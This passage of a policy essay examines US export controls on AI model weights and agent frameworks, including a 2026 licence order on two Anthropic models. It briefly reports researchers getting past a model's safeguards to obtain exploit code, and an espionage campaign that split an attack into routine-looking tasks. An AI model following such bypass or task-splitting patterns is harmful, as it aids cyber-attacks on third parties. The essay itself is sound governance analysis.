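The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule put model weights on the control list for the first time. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the new entry, 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, unless the recipient was from one of 18 close partner countries and stored them securely. Officials would have reviewed applications for recipients from other countries with a presumption of refusal.

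The entry excluded open weights and any closed model that had less training than it would take to match the best open model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

A closed model built from an open one had a separate test. Let B be the training that went into the open model and A the training that the company added. The entry applied if

A > 2.5 × 10²⁵ and A > 0.25 × (A + B)

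Suppose the open model took 10²⁶ operations to train. The control would not have applied to a company that added 3 × 10²⁵ operations, because that is 23 per cent of the total, but a company that added 4 × 10²⁵, or 29 per cent, would have needed a licence.

Building a framework adds no training, so A stays at zero no matter how much the framework improves the model's work. Under this entry, a company could have exported an open model inside any framework, however capable, without a licence.

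The rule affected some software around the model, but only to protect the weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that companies seeking the broadest permission to install chips abroad had to restrict model access to narrow interfaces and slow data transfers so that nobody could quickly copy the weights. The paper also warns that exempting open weights would give foreign developers a reason to publish their models, much as the exclusion for published code gives developers a reason to publish their frameworks.

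On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The formal rescission came only in November 2026, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports, though many accounts treat the 2025 announcement as the end of the rule. The entry for weights was therefore still in the regulations, but unenforced, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

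### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Anthropic needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

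Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The government had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

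A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

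Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If the results are right, the letter denied foreign attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

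Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so both models stayed off for everyone for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved organisations.

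In between, Anthropic had changed the software around the model. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company describes no change to the model itself. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, which may have mattered as much to officials as the classifier.

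The classifier corresponds to V in Guo and colleagues' formula, the part of a framework that checks and constrains the model. Officials seem to have judged the model and its safeguards together, as supporters of whole-system control would recommend. A rule based only on the weights would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same item.

The Commerce Department acted quickly. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision had no interagency review and didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the department never published the order in the Federal Register. Other companies therefore have no official standard for judging whether their own products might prompt such a letter.

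*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards the government could adopt. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than it could with tools it already has. Under a capability-based standard, they ask only whether the model can do something sensitive. The second is easier to apply because officials don't need to know everything available abroad. It also lets them act before a dangerous capability has spread.

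The choice of standard would matter even more for frameworks. An incremental-risk standard would probably leave most coding agents uncontrolled, because foreign buyers already have comparable ones. A capability-based standard could cover almost any coding agent with a strong enough model, including agents built from free code.

### Products built on the two models

Lutnick named only the two models, but products that used them lost access too. On 12 June GitHub suspended Fable 5 in all versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, including the command-line and cloud agents. Copilot stayed available with other Claude models, such as Opus 4.8 (GitHub, 2026).

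Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the licence requirement could apply to any internal tool or autonomous agent that sent requests to the models. An agent set to always use Anthropic's newest model might do so without its operator noticing. If a foreign employee used such an agent in an American office, the company might be making an unlicensed export.

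The restriction affected these products only through the model. Copilot users who lost Fable 5 could switch to the next-best model in the same framework, and a company could make its agent lawful again by changing one setting. If the government had restricted Copilot's framework but not Fable 5, foreign users could have reached the same model through another framework.

### What is exported when the model stays in the United States

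American law treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program, which computers run and people can hardly read. If frameworks were on the control list, an American company could let a foreign engineer in its US office use a compiled agent, but might need a licence to show the engineer the agent's source code.

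Fable 5 and Mythos 5 never left Anthropic's control, so the government's case depended on what it counted as the export. Rozenshtein considers whether the export could be the weights, the model's answers, or any access to the running model.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only people who can obtain them, such as some of Anthropic's foreign researchers, so ordinary users abroad could keep using the models as before.

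The second possibility is to treat a model's answer as an export if it contains controlled technical information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already allows this, because the definition of technology depends on the information itself, not on who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions. All of them produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category, though nobody built the items described to check whether the information was correct.

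This approach is hard to apply because the supplier would have to classify each answer and know the user's nationality. It also doesn't match the letter, which named the models but no particular kind of answer.

Lutnick's letter fits the third possibility, that any access is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that interpretation. A user sees only the model's replies, not its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud isn't an export, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on BIS's website in June.

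The government's best argument is that access to a model can transfer some of the capability in its weights through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review replies that giving someone object code isn't a deemed export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. This is a persuasive reading of the current rules, but distillation is still a security problem. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

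The result for a framework also depends on where the software runs. Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks an American agent to repair a payment program, and the framework calls a model on a server in Virginia. The table shows what would leave the United States under each reading.

| What counts as the export | Framework on a US server | Framework on the engineer's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing | No part of the model, only a copy of the framework |
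| Each answer | The finished result | Every message and tool call from the model |
| Access to the model | The engineer's use of the model | The engineer's use of the model, plus a copy of the framework |

If the weights are the export, the engineer can use the agent freely. The laptop's copy of the framework is itself an export if the code is unpublished, but it normally needs no licence because it isn't on the control list.

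If each answer is an export, the agent may make hundreds of exports in one job. Most would be harmless, such as a request to run a test. But a framework can combine harmless answers into something that would need a licence, much as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign divided an attack into tasks that looked routine. It is then unclear who the exporter is. Just Security argues that the company that developed and deployed the model is responsible, but with an agent like Copilot, one company supplies the model and another assembles the result.

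If access counts as the export, the engineer needs a licence for the restricted model but can use the same framework with any other model. What the framework adds to the model does not create a licence requirement under any of these readings.

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate foreign access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items that export law already covers. Those could include an unpublished framework on an American server, so BIS might be able to restrict a hosted agent even if none of its code left the country. BIS would still have to write a rule that applied to frameworks. The Senate hasn't passed the bill, which lapses when the new Congress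 begins in January 2027.

### Renting chips in other countries

In November 2026 BIS found a way to restrict some remote access without waiting for Congress. Chinese companies couldn't freely buy advanced American chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia.

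Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. A data centre that was above the limit when the rule took effect has 90 days to get a licence.

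Large agent runs need this kind of computing power. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, about 410,000 a second. A cluster of 750 chips could match that only if each chip produced about 550 tokens a second, which is probably realistic for a fairly small model but may not be for a very large one. At the same rates, the 60 agents in China's draft threshold would need only about five chips. The rule could limit a Chinese company that wants to run thousands of agents, but it does little to stop one that wants to run a few dozen.

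The rule may also apply to some hosted agents. It covers remote computing used to train or supply models for companies from restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An American company that ran agents for Chinese customers in a Malaysian data centre might need a licence if it used enough chips. The same service hosted in Virginia appears to fall outside the rule, which applies to exported chips.

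This approach can't easily extend to frameworks. BIS can attach conditions to a chip when it leaves the country and hold the data centre to them later, because the chip is a physical object with a known owner. A framework isn't tied to such an object, and a customer can switch to another framework without buying hardware.

### Promoting exports of complete AI packages

The government restricts some AI exports but is trying to increase others. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI technology, directing the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers. Each package must include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular uses. The order lists software engineering as an example of such a use, so a package could well include a coding agent and its framework.

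Companies with approved packages can get diplomatic support and federal financing, but they still have to follow export controls. This support is compatible with the controls if they apply mainly to adversaries. When the government abandoned the Diffusion rule, Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries.

The letter to Anthropic also applied to allies. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that the ability to "turn off the switch" would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them. Customers could turn to Chinese models, which by mid-2026 handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to National Law Review.

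A worldwide licence requirement for frameworks would create the same problem for the export programme, because a foreign hospital or bank could no longer be sure of receiving updates to the agent it bought. A requirement limited to China and other restricted countries would avoid most of that problem. But it would have little effect on coding agents, since developers in those countries can already download most of the leading American frameworks.

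## How a rule could define a controlled framework

Premise 5 is that a rule can define a controlled framework without catching ordinary software. The rule could look at a framework's test score, its features, its developers' purpose, or its buyer and what the buyer will do with it. These approaches give very different results for five products:

- a 100-line loop with one agent and one tool, such as the core of mini-SWE-agent;
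- a general coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex;
- a workflow tool with 200 connectors and no autonomy, which might copy each web order into a spreadsheet and email the warehouse, following rules that a person wrote;
- a cyber-security agent system that finds software flaws and writes attack code to prove they are real;
- a model that writes its own framework after it reaches the user.

The table applies one example of each definition. The numbers are from China's October draft, which combines them with other conditions.

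| Product | Scores 90% on a set test | Has 200 tools or 60 agents | Specially designed for cyber-attack | Going to a foreign military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-line loop | With the best models | No | No | Covered |
| General coding agent | With the best models | Probably | No | Covered |
| Workflow tool | Perhaps, because its rules are fixed | Yes | No | Covered |
| Cyber-security agents | Depends on the test | Possibly | Depends on the design | Covered |
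| Model that writes its own framework | No framework to test yet | No framework to inspect yet | No | Covered, as a model |

Only the last column has a clear answer in every row, because a rule about buyers doesn't need to define a framework. Such a rule depends on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and infers that awareness when an exporter wilfully avoids the facts. A company that sells to a foreign ministry knows a good deal about its customer, while one that lets anyone sign up with an email address may know almost nothing.

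### The same code on both sides of a line

An agent that only just meets China's 90 per cent line for subtasks still fails most 20-step jobs. Above that line, success on the whole job (p²⁰, if each subtask succeeds independently with probability p) rises steeply:

| Success on each subtask | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

The agents a government might worry about are far above the line, where gaining a few points on each subtask makes an unreliable agent useful.

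The result also depends on what counts as a subtask. If an agent just meets the draft's thresholds, with 20 subtasks and 90 per cent success on each, its developer could instead describe the same work as 10 larger subtasks with 81 per cent success on each. The agent would still finish 12 per cent of jobs, since 0.81¹⁰ equals 0.9²⁰, but it would fall below both the 90 per cent threshold and the minimum of 20 subtasks.

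A better model can raise a framework's performance above the threshold without any change to the framework's code. Suppose a framework completes 88 per cent of subtasks with the model its developer used for testing, and the developer exports it without a licence. Six months later, the buyer connects a newer model and the agent completes 95 per cent, which puts it above the threshold although nobody has exported anything new.

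Whether a framework crosses a benchmark threshold can depend on the model it runs. Under a threshold of 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent, one of the simplest frameworks, would have been uncontrolled when running Opus 4.7 and controlled when running Opus 5.

### Who would run the test, and with which model

Officials would have to choose a reference model and test every framework with it to get a stable answer. For comparing models, Zhang and colleagues recommend holding the framework fixed instead. They also propose a standard disclosure card that records the tools, step limits, memory, retry rules, checks and permissions behind a score. An exporter could file something like it with a licence application, though the researchers designed it for benchmarks.

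Officials couldn't just require testing with the strongest model, because which model is strongest depends partly on the framework. Zhang's team tested three models with three frameworks. There are nine ways to choose two of those models and two of those frameworks, and in six of them, changing the framework reversed the order of the models. A fixed reference model avoids this problem but soon becomes outdated. Officials could replace it every few months, but developers would then have to keep retesting products they had already classified. Keeping it for years would make the scores a poor guide to the agents people use.

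Choosing the tasks is just as difficult. Developers can tune a framework to score badly on a public test. A secret test is harder to manipulate, but developers couldn't use it to find out whether a product needs a licence. A general coding test might miss a system that is excellent at attacking computers but mediocre at everything else.

Chance would also put some products on the wrong side of the threshold. An agent with a true success rate of 92 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of scoring below 90 on a test of 100 tasks. A developer who ran the test five times and filed only the lowest result would have about a 62 per cent chance of reporting a score below 90. Government laboratories could prevent this by running the tests themselves, but they would need enough staff and computing power to keep up with products that change every week.

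Developers could stay below a threshold in subtler ways. Suppose an agent completes 89 per cent of subtasks and its developer exports it with the retry function switched off. The buyer switches it on, and now a reliable checker catches each failure and the agent tries once more. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, success per subtask rises to 1 − 0.11², or about 99 per cent. This single change of setting raises success on the 20-subtask job from 10 to 78 per cent.

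### Counting tools and agents

An official can check features without running a test, but the easiest features to count have little to do with what an agent can do. Zhang's team cites the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw the agent's success rate rise from 80 to 100 per cent.

A threshold based on the number of tools would cover the workflow tool, which has 200 connectors, but not the 100-line loop, whose only tool is a command line. A command line can start nearly any program on the computer, including more copies of the agent, so the rule would have to specify whether it counts as one tool or thousands. A developer could also stay under a threshold of 200 by selling the product with 199 connectors and offering the rest as a separate download.

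The rule could add a requirement for autonomy and cover only software in which a model chooses the next action. This would exclude the workflow tool, but it would cover the 100-line loop and every other agent, because letting a model choose the next action is what makes software an agent. It might also cover the workflow tool again as soon as its maker let a model decide whether an email was a complaint. The rule could instead cover only software in which a model makes many decisions in a row without human approval, but in most coding agents the user decides how often to approve.

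Defining a controlled framework by any list of features doesn't help when a model writes its own framework. This case is realistic because a basic framework is short and, as Zhang's team notes, research systems such as AutoHarness already write or improve frameworks automatically. If a foreign user asks a hosted American model for a framework, the code first exists as the model's answer. Officials would then have to control the model itself, either by treating its answer as the export or by restricting access to it.

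### What "specially designed" means

Export officials have long used definitions based on purpose. Many entries on the American control list cover items "specially designed" for some function, and the regulations define that phrase in two stages. The first stage covers items whose development gave them properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function or performance that the entry describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* confirm that this applies to software when an entry names a particular function. The second stage provides several exclusions, including one for software developed for general use.

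The regulations illustrate the first stage with a garage-door opener. It sends an encoded electrical signal that someone could use to set off explosives. But it has neither the range nor the level of encoding that purpose-built firing equipment usually needs, so it isn't specially designed for explosives. Similarly, attackers can use a general coding agent, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed, but its developers gave it the properties that any programmer wants.

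A developer who relies on the general-purpose exclusion needs documents from the time of development, such as design plans, marketing plans or contracts. This makes it risky to relabel an attack system as a general product just before exporting it. It also burdens small open-source projects that later become private products, since their early developers may have written down little about their plans.

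A related term, "required", limits controls on know-how and some software to the parts that give a product its controlled performance or features. In the official example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Technologies A, B and C together can reach at most 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes the product to 400 MHz or more, so only D and E are "required".

The same reasoning, applied to a framework, would single out the component that lifts an agent over a performance threshold, such as an unusually good verifier. This would work until a better model reached the threshold in a plain loop without the verifier. The verifier would then no longer be responsible for reaching the threshold, and the know-how behind it might no longer be controlled, even though it was as useful as before.

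### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The closest precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement's set of controls on hacking software. The Arrangement's member states, which numbered 41 in 2015 and do not include China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. Each member applies the lists through its own laws, and the others cannot veto its exports (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*).

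In the early 2010s, journalists and campaigners revealed that repressive governments were using commercial surveillance technology. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement responded in December 2013 by adding controls related to "intrusion software". The digital-rights group Access Now cites the products of FinFisher and Hacking Team as examples of what the controls were for. These products gave customers remote access to other people's computers and phones.

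Under the definition, intrusion software evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's standard execution path so that the program runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and a few other categories.

As Just Security pointed out, the members controlled software that developers had specially built to work with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. For example, a company might sell a police force a console from which an officer can pick a phone, send a hidden program to it and read its messages. The hidden program is the intrusion software, and the console is the controlled item. The list also covered technology for developing intrusion software.

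This two-step design was apparently meant to let researchers keep exchanging samples of malicious code. It resembles separate control of agent frameworks because it regulates the software that directs another program without regulating that program itself.

### The American proposal and the researchers' objections

The United States tried to apply the new controls in May 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for every destination but Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. It would have covered penetration-testing products and private research on how to exploit software flaws. Officials could have asked applicants for source code and would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker.

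In October 2014, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues had already argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the definition covered ordinary engineering techniques. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a running program and changes its execution path. Engineers use it to repair, monitor and debug software, yet on the researchers' reading it was both intrusion software and a controlled tool for making intrusion software.

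Bratus and colleagues' objection to the two-step design is especially relevant to agents. Security researchers exchange samples of malicious code, but they also exchange the tools and frameworks that find flaws and generate attacks automatically, and the rule controlled these tools and frameworks. Bratus and colleagues added that most progress in software engineering comes from automation, so controlling automation would hold back defenders as well.

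*The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) makes a deeper criticism, that the definition tacitly depends on intent even though its drafters wanted it to be purely technical. It refers to a program's "standard execution path", which is whatever the programmers meant the program to do. The code doesn't specify this, and the programmers often can't say exactly what they meant. "Subtask" and "autonomous" have the same weakness in a rule on agents, because both depend on how someone chose to divide the work between the model, the software and the user.

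Even supporters of surveillance controls worried about the wording. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* described the difficulty of finding language broad enough to cover variants of a product but narrow enough to exclude everything else. EFF (2015) and other civil-society groups documented abuses that surveillance exports had made possible, but warned that the American proposal would harm research and testing tools and asked for a narrower rule.

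The bureau received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. The government decided that rewriting its own proposal wouldn't be enough, so it went back to the other Wassenaar members.

### The narrower rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three main changes that came out of the talks in 2016 and 2017. The original text covered software for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, and the new text covers software for its "command and control". A note exempts technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. Another exempts software that only delivers updates, with the permission of the system's owner.

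The United States then added its own limits based on the buyer and the use. Its rule, published in October 2021, created a licence exception for most destinations. Exporters generally still need a licence to supply government users in a long list of countries. They also need one for private users in countries such as China and Russia, unless the buyer is, for example, a bank, a hospital or an American company's subsidiary. Private buyers who need the item to fix a flaw or respond to an attack are exempt too. The exception never applies if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's permission.

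The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) show that the need for a licence can depend on the user. In one example, an American expert needs no licence to train a foreign company's security team in a country of concern. The same lesson with the same software requires one if officials from that country's government join the session.

The same guidance confirms that the rule doesn't cover published code or require a licence to export an attack program on its own. Running a testing tool on a foreign client's systems from an American server isn't an export, in line with the bureau's earlier advice on cloud software.

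According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, the controls took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar members agreed to them. A final version that May closed a gap for testing tools that contain encryption, which have their own licence exception. That exception now includes the same test of what the exporter has reason to know, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Finalizes Cybersecurity Export Control Rule* (2022).

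The bureau expected the 2021 rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year, with paperwork costing $2,520 at about half an hour per application and $30 an hour. That estimate excludes the cost of working out whether a product is covered, and the bureau's guidance on coverage runs to 34 questions and answers. Still, a rule that produces 170 applications a year is far narrower than the one researchers feared in 2015.

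### What carries over to agent frameworks

The exemptions would work well in a rule on frameworks, which could leave out published code, security updates and work on fixing flaws, and could treat a foreign hospital differently from a foreign army. The rule would need these limits from the start, because a developer may issue several updates a week.

The two-step definition would work poorly for agent frameworks. It works for intrusion software, as far as it does, because it covers a fairly small group. Few companies build products to command programs that hide from a computer's owner. Agent frameworks command language models, which more than a billion people use. A rule on software "specially designed for the command and control of AI models" would cover customer-service chatbots, homework helpers and the workflow tool once it called a model.

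The slow timetable is another problem. Eight years was tolerable for spyware consoles because their basic function hardly changed, but coding agents change so quickly that a technical definition might cover every product on the market before officials had finished consulting on it. The United States could act much faster alone, but foreign suppliers could then sell products that American suppliers were barred from exporting. Moving faster also has a risk, because without the long consultation officials might have adopted the 2015 version.

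### The case for a narrow entry

The best reply to all this is that a government could list only unpublished software that developers specially designed to direct AI agents in one dangerous activity, such as breaking into computers, and add the exemptions from the 2021 rule. It wouldn't need to define agent frameworks in general. The list would leave out the 100-line loop, the general coding agent and the workflow tool. It would cover a private cyber-security system if its design documents showed that it was for attack, but the maker could still send it to most foreign banks and hospitals without applying for a licence.

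China's draft contains entries of this kind alongside its general thresholds for agents. 荣 reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Both entries name a task, so a company can tell fairly easily whether they might apply to it. The entry on finding flaws could still cover a great many defensive tools.

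Test scores would be more useful under a narrow entry, because officials could consult them in licensing decisions instead of using them to define the controlled item. Officials could ask how much the product adds to what the buyer can do with free software and the same model. A rough answer would be enough for a decision about one buyer, whereas a threshold in the definition has to be right for everyone.

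The United States may already have an entry that covers some agent frameworks for cyber-attack. The 2021 rule covers software specially designed for the "generation" of intrusion software, and Bratus and colleagues warned in 2014 that this word would cover tools that write attacks automatically. The rule probably covers an unpublished agent system built to write attacks that get past a computer's defences, although the drafters weren't thinking of AI. This is good evidence that a workable definition is possible, but it also means that a new entry for agents would add little to the control of cyber-attack tools.

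A purpose-based entry has gaps that careful drafting can't close. It doesn't cover general coding agents, even though Claude Code did well on the flaws planted for the AI Cyber Challenge. A company could also sell a general framework and let the buyer add the dangerous part, which might be a few pages of written instructions. Those instructions could count as controlled technology if someone exported them, but a skilled buyer could write them in their own country.

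Private software that coordinates thousands of agents on a research problem has perhaps the best claim to protection, but it is the hardest system to define. A control list could not define it by its purpose, because "research" is far too broad. A threshold of, say, 1,000 agents would be easy to state, but a company could avoid it by running ten groups of 999. The threshold could also cover ordinary software for managing data centres, which already starts and supervises thousands of programs at once. The research system differs from such software in how well it combines the agents' findings, and nobody has yet published a standard way to measure that.

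## Other ways to govern frameworks

Premise 6 is that no other instrument works better than an export licence for frameworks. A government has at least four alternatives. It can require tests of the complete agent, put duties on companies that develop AI, set conditions on access to models, or make security rules for organisations that use agents. All four can work with a loose definition of a framework, so officials can avoid having to define one precisely, which is the hardest part of writing a control list. The alternatives are mostly better than a licence at reducing harm, but only company duties do much to keep a private framework from a foreign rival.

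### Testing the complete agent

Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities wants to know the most that a user could get out of it, and that depends on the framework. If F is the set of frameworks the tester tries, a sensible estimate for model m is its highest score in any of them:

R(m) = max S(m, f), for f in F

Unlike an official applying a control list, the tester doesn't have to decide how much of the score is due to the framework. But the estimate's accuracy depends on which frameworks are in the set F. On CORE-Bench, for example, an outsider's framework did far better than the team's own. Testers can't include frameworks that haven't been written yet, but they can leave a safety margin or repeat the tests later.

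Existing laws put most duties on the model's developer. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Both state laws apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

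Suppose company A trains a model above all these thresholds and finds that it completes 20 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. A year later company B, which trains no models, publishes a framework that lets the same model complete 60 per cent of them. Company B has added no training, so none of the three laws treats it as the developer of a new model.

In Europe, company A probably has to take company B's kind of work into account. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to developers of models with systemic risk and not to AI systems, but under its principle of contextual risk assessment, developers should consider other software that people may foreseeably build the model into. Company A should therefore have tested its model in good frameworks before release, and company B's result gives it a reason to test again. The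 code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Company B may have separate duties as the supplier of an AI system, which depend mainly on what people use the system for.

Under the two state laws, company A must publish a safety plan and follow it. What it wrote in the plan largely determines whether it tests again when someone else's software improves its model. It must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but by then the harm may already have happened.

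Legal scholars have criticised the European approach for this gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Kontosis, who finds that the Act leaves responsibility for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved, and Carey, who objects that it lets private companies define the risks. The gap is wider for a model below the threshold, because there may be no requirement to test the combination. *Beyond Training* also lists four known ways to get leading capabilities from a model that stays under a training threshold. One is to use far more computing power than usual when running the model, as a framework does when it starts many agents or makes many attempts.

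Changing the threshold wouldn't help much. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Commission can amend the European figure as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. But no training threshold, however low, measures what company B did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a better starting point. It counts both models and systems as frontier AI if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. An auditor could then examine company B's agent as a product, although the choice of benchmarks would again matter a lot.

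Whole-system testing works best for a hosted agent whose supplier controls both the framework and the model and can test exactly what customers will use, and worst when a user combines a free framework with a free model at home. It doesn't protect a national lead in either case, since a rival can copy an agent that has passed every safety test.

### Duties on the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. One of their arguments is that a system's abilities and risks increasingly come from its scaffolding and the computing power used to run it, and a rule triggered by the model's training misses those sources. They ask whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel is less dangerous than one large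 model just because each small model took less training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They leave the developer's duties open, and these could range from simple disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants. In one version, the company would regularly report major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models or systems. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities greatly, including building an existing model into a new system.

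Suppose a laboratory improves its framework so much over six months that an unchanged model can do far more. The company-based rule would require the laboratory to disclose the gain, while under a model-based rule lawyers would argue about whether this was a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An agent whose supplier updates it every few days is more like a bank's product than a medicine, whose maker doesn't usually do anything to make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

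A company-based rule could also help protect a national lead. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it. A duty to protect such secrets and vet employees would cover an unpublished system for coordinating thousands of agents, which is very hard to define in a control list. Officials also wouldn't have to describe the system in public, which Ball and Ramakrishnan warn could give away valuable secrets. But a security duty guards only against theft and leaks, so the owner could still sell the system abroad.

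The sample law counts only spending on developing or training advanced models, so a company that makes only frameworks could spend heavily on orchestration around other companies' models without being covered. Manus would have fallen outside the law even if it counted that spending, since its annualised revenue was only a little over $100 million when Meta bought it. Lawmakers could include spending on agent systems and lower the limit, but that would burden the start-ups that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare. Even a low limit might miss dangerous work, since each team in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge had only $135,000 for computing and model use.

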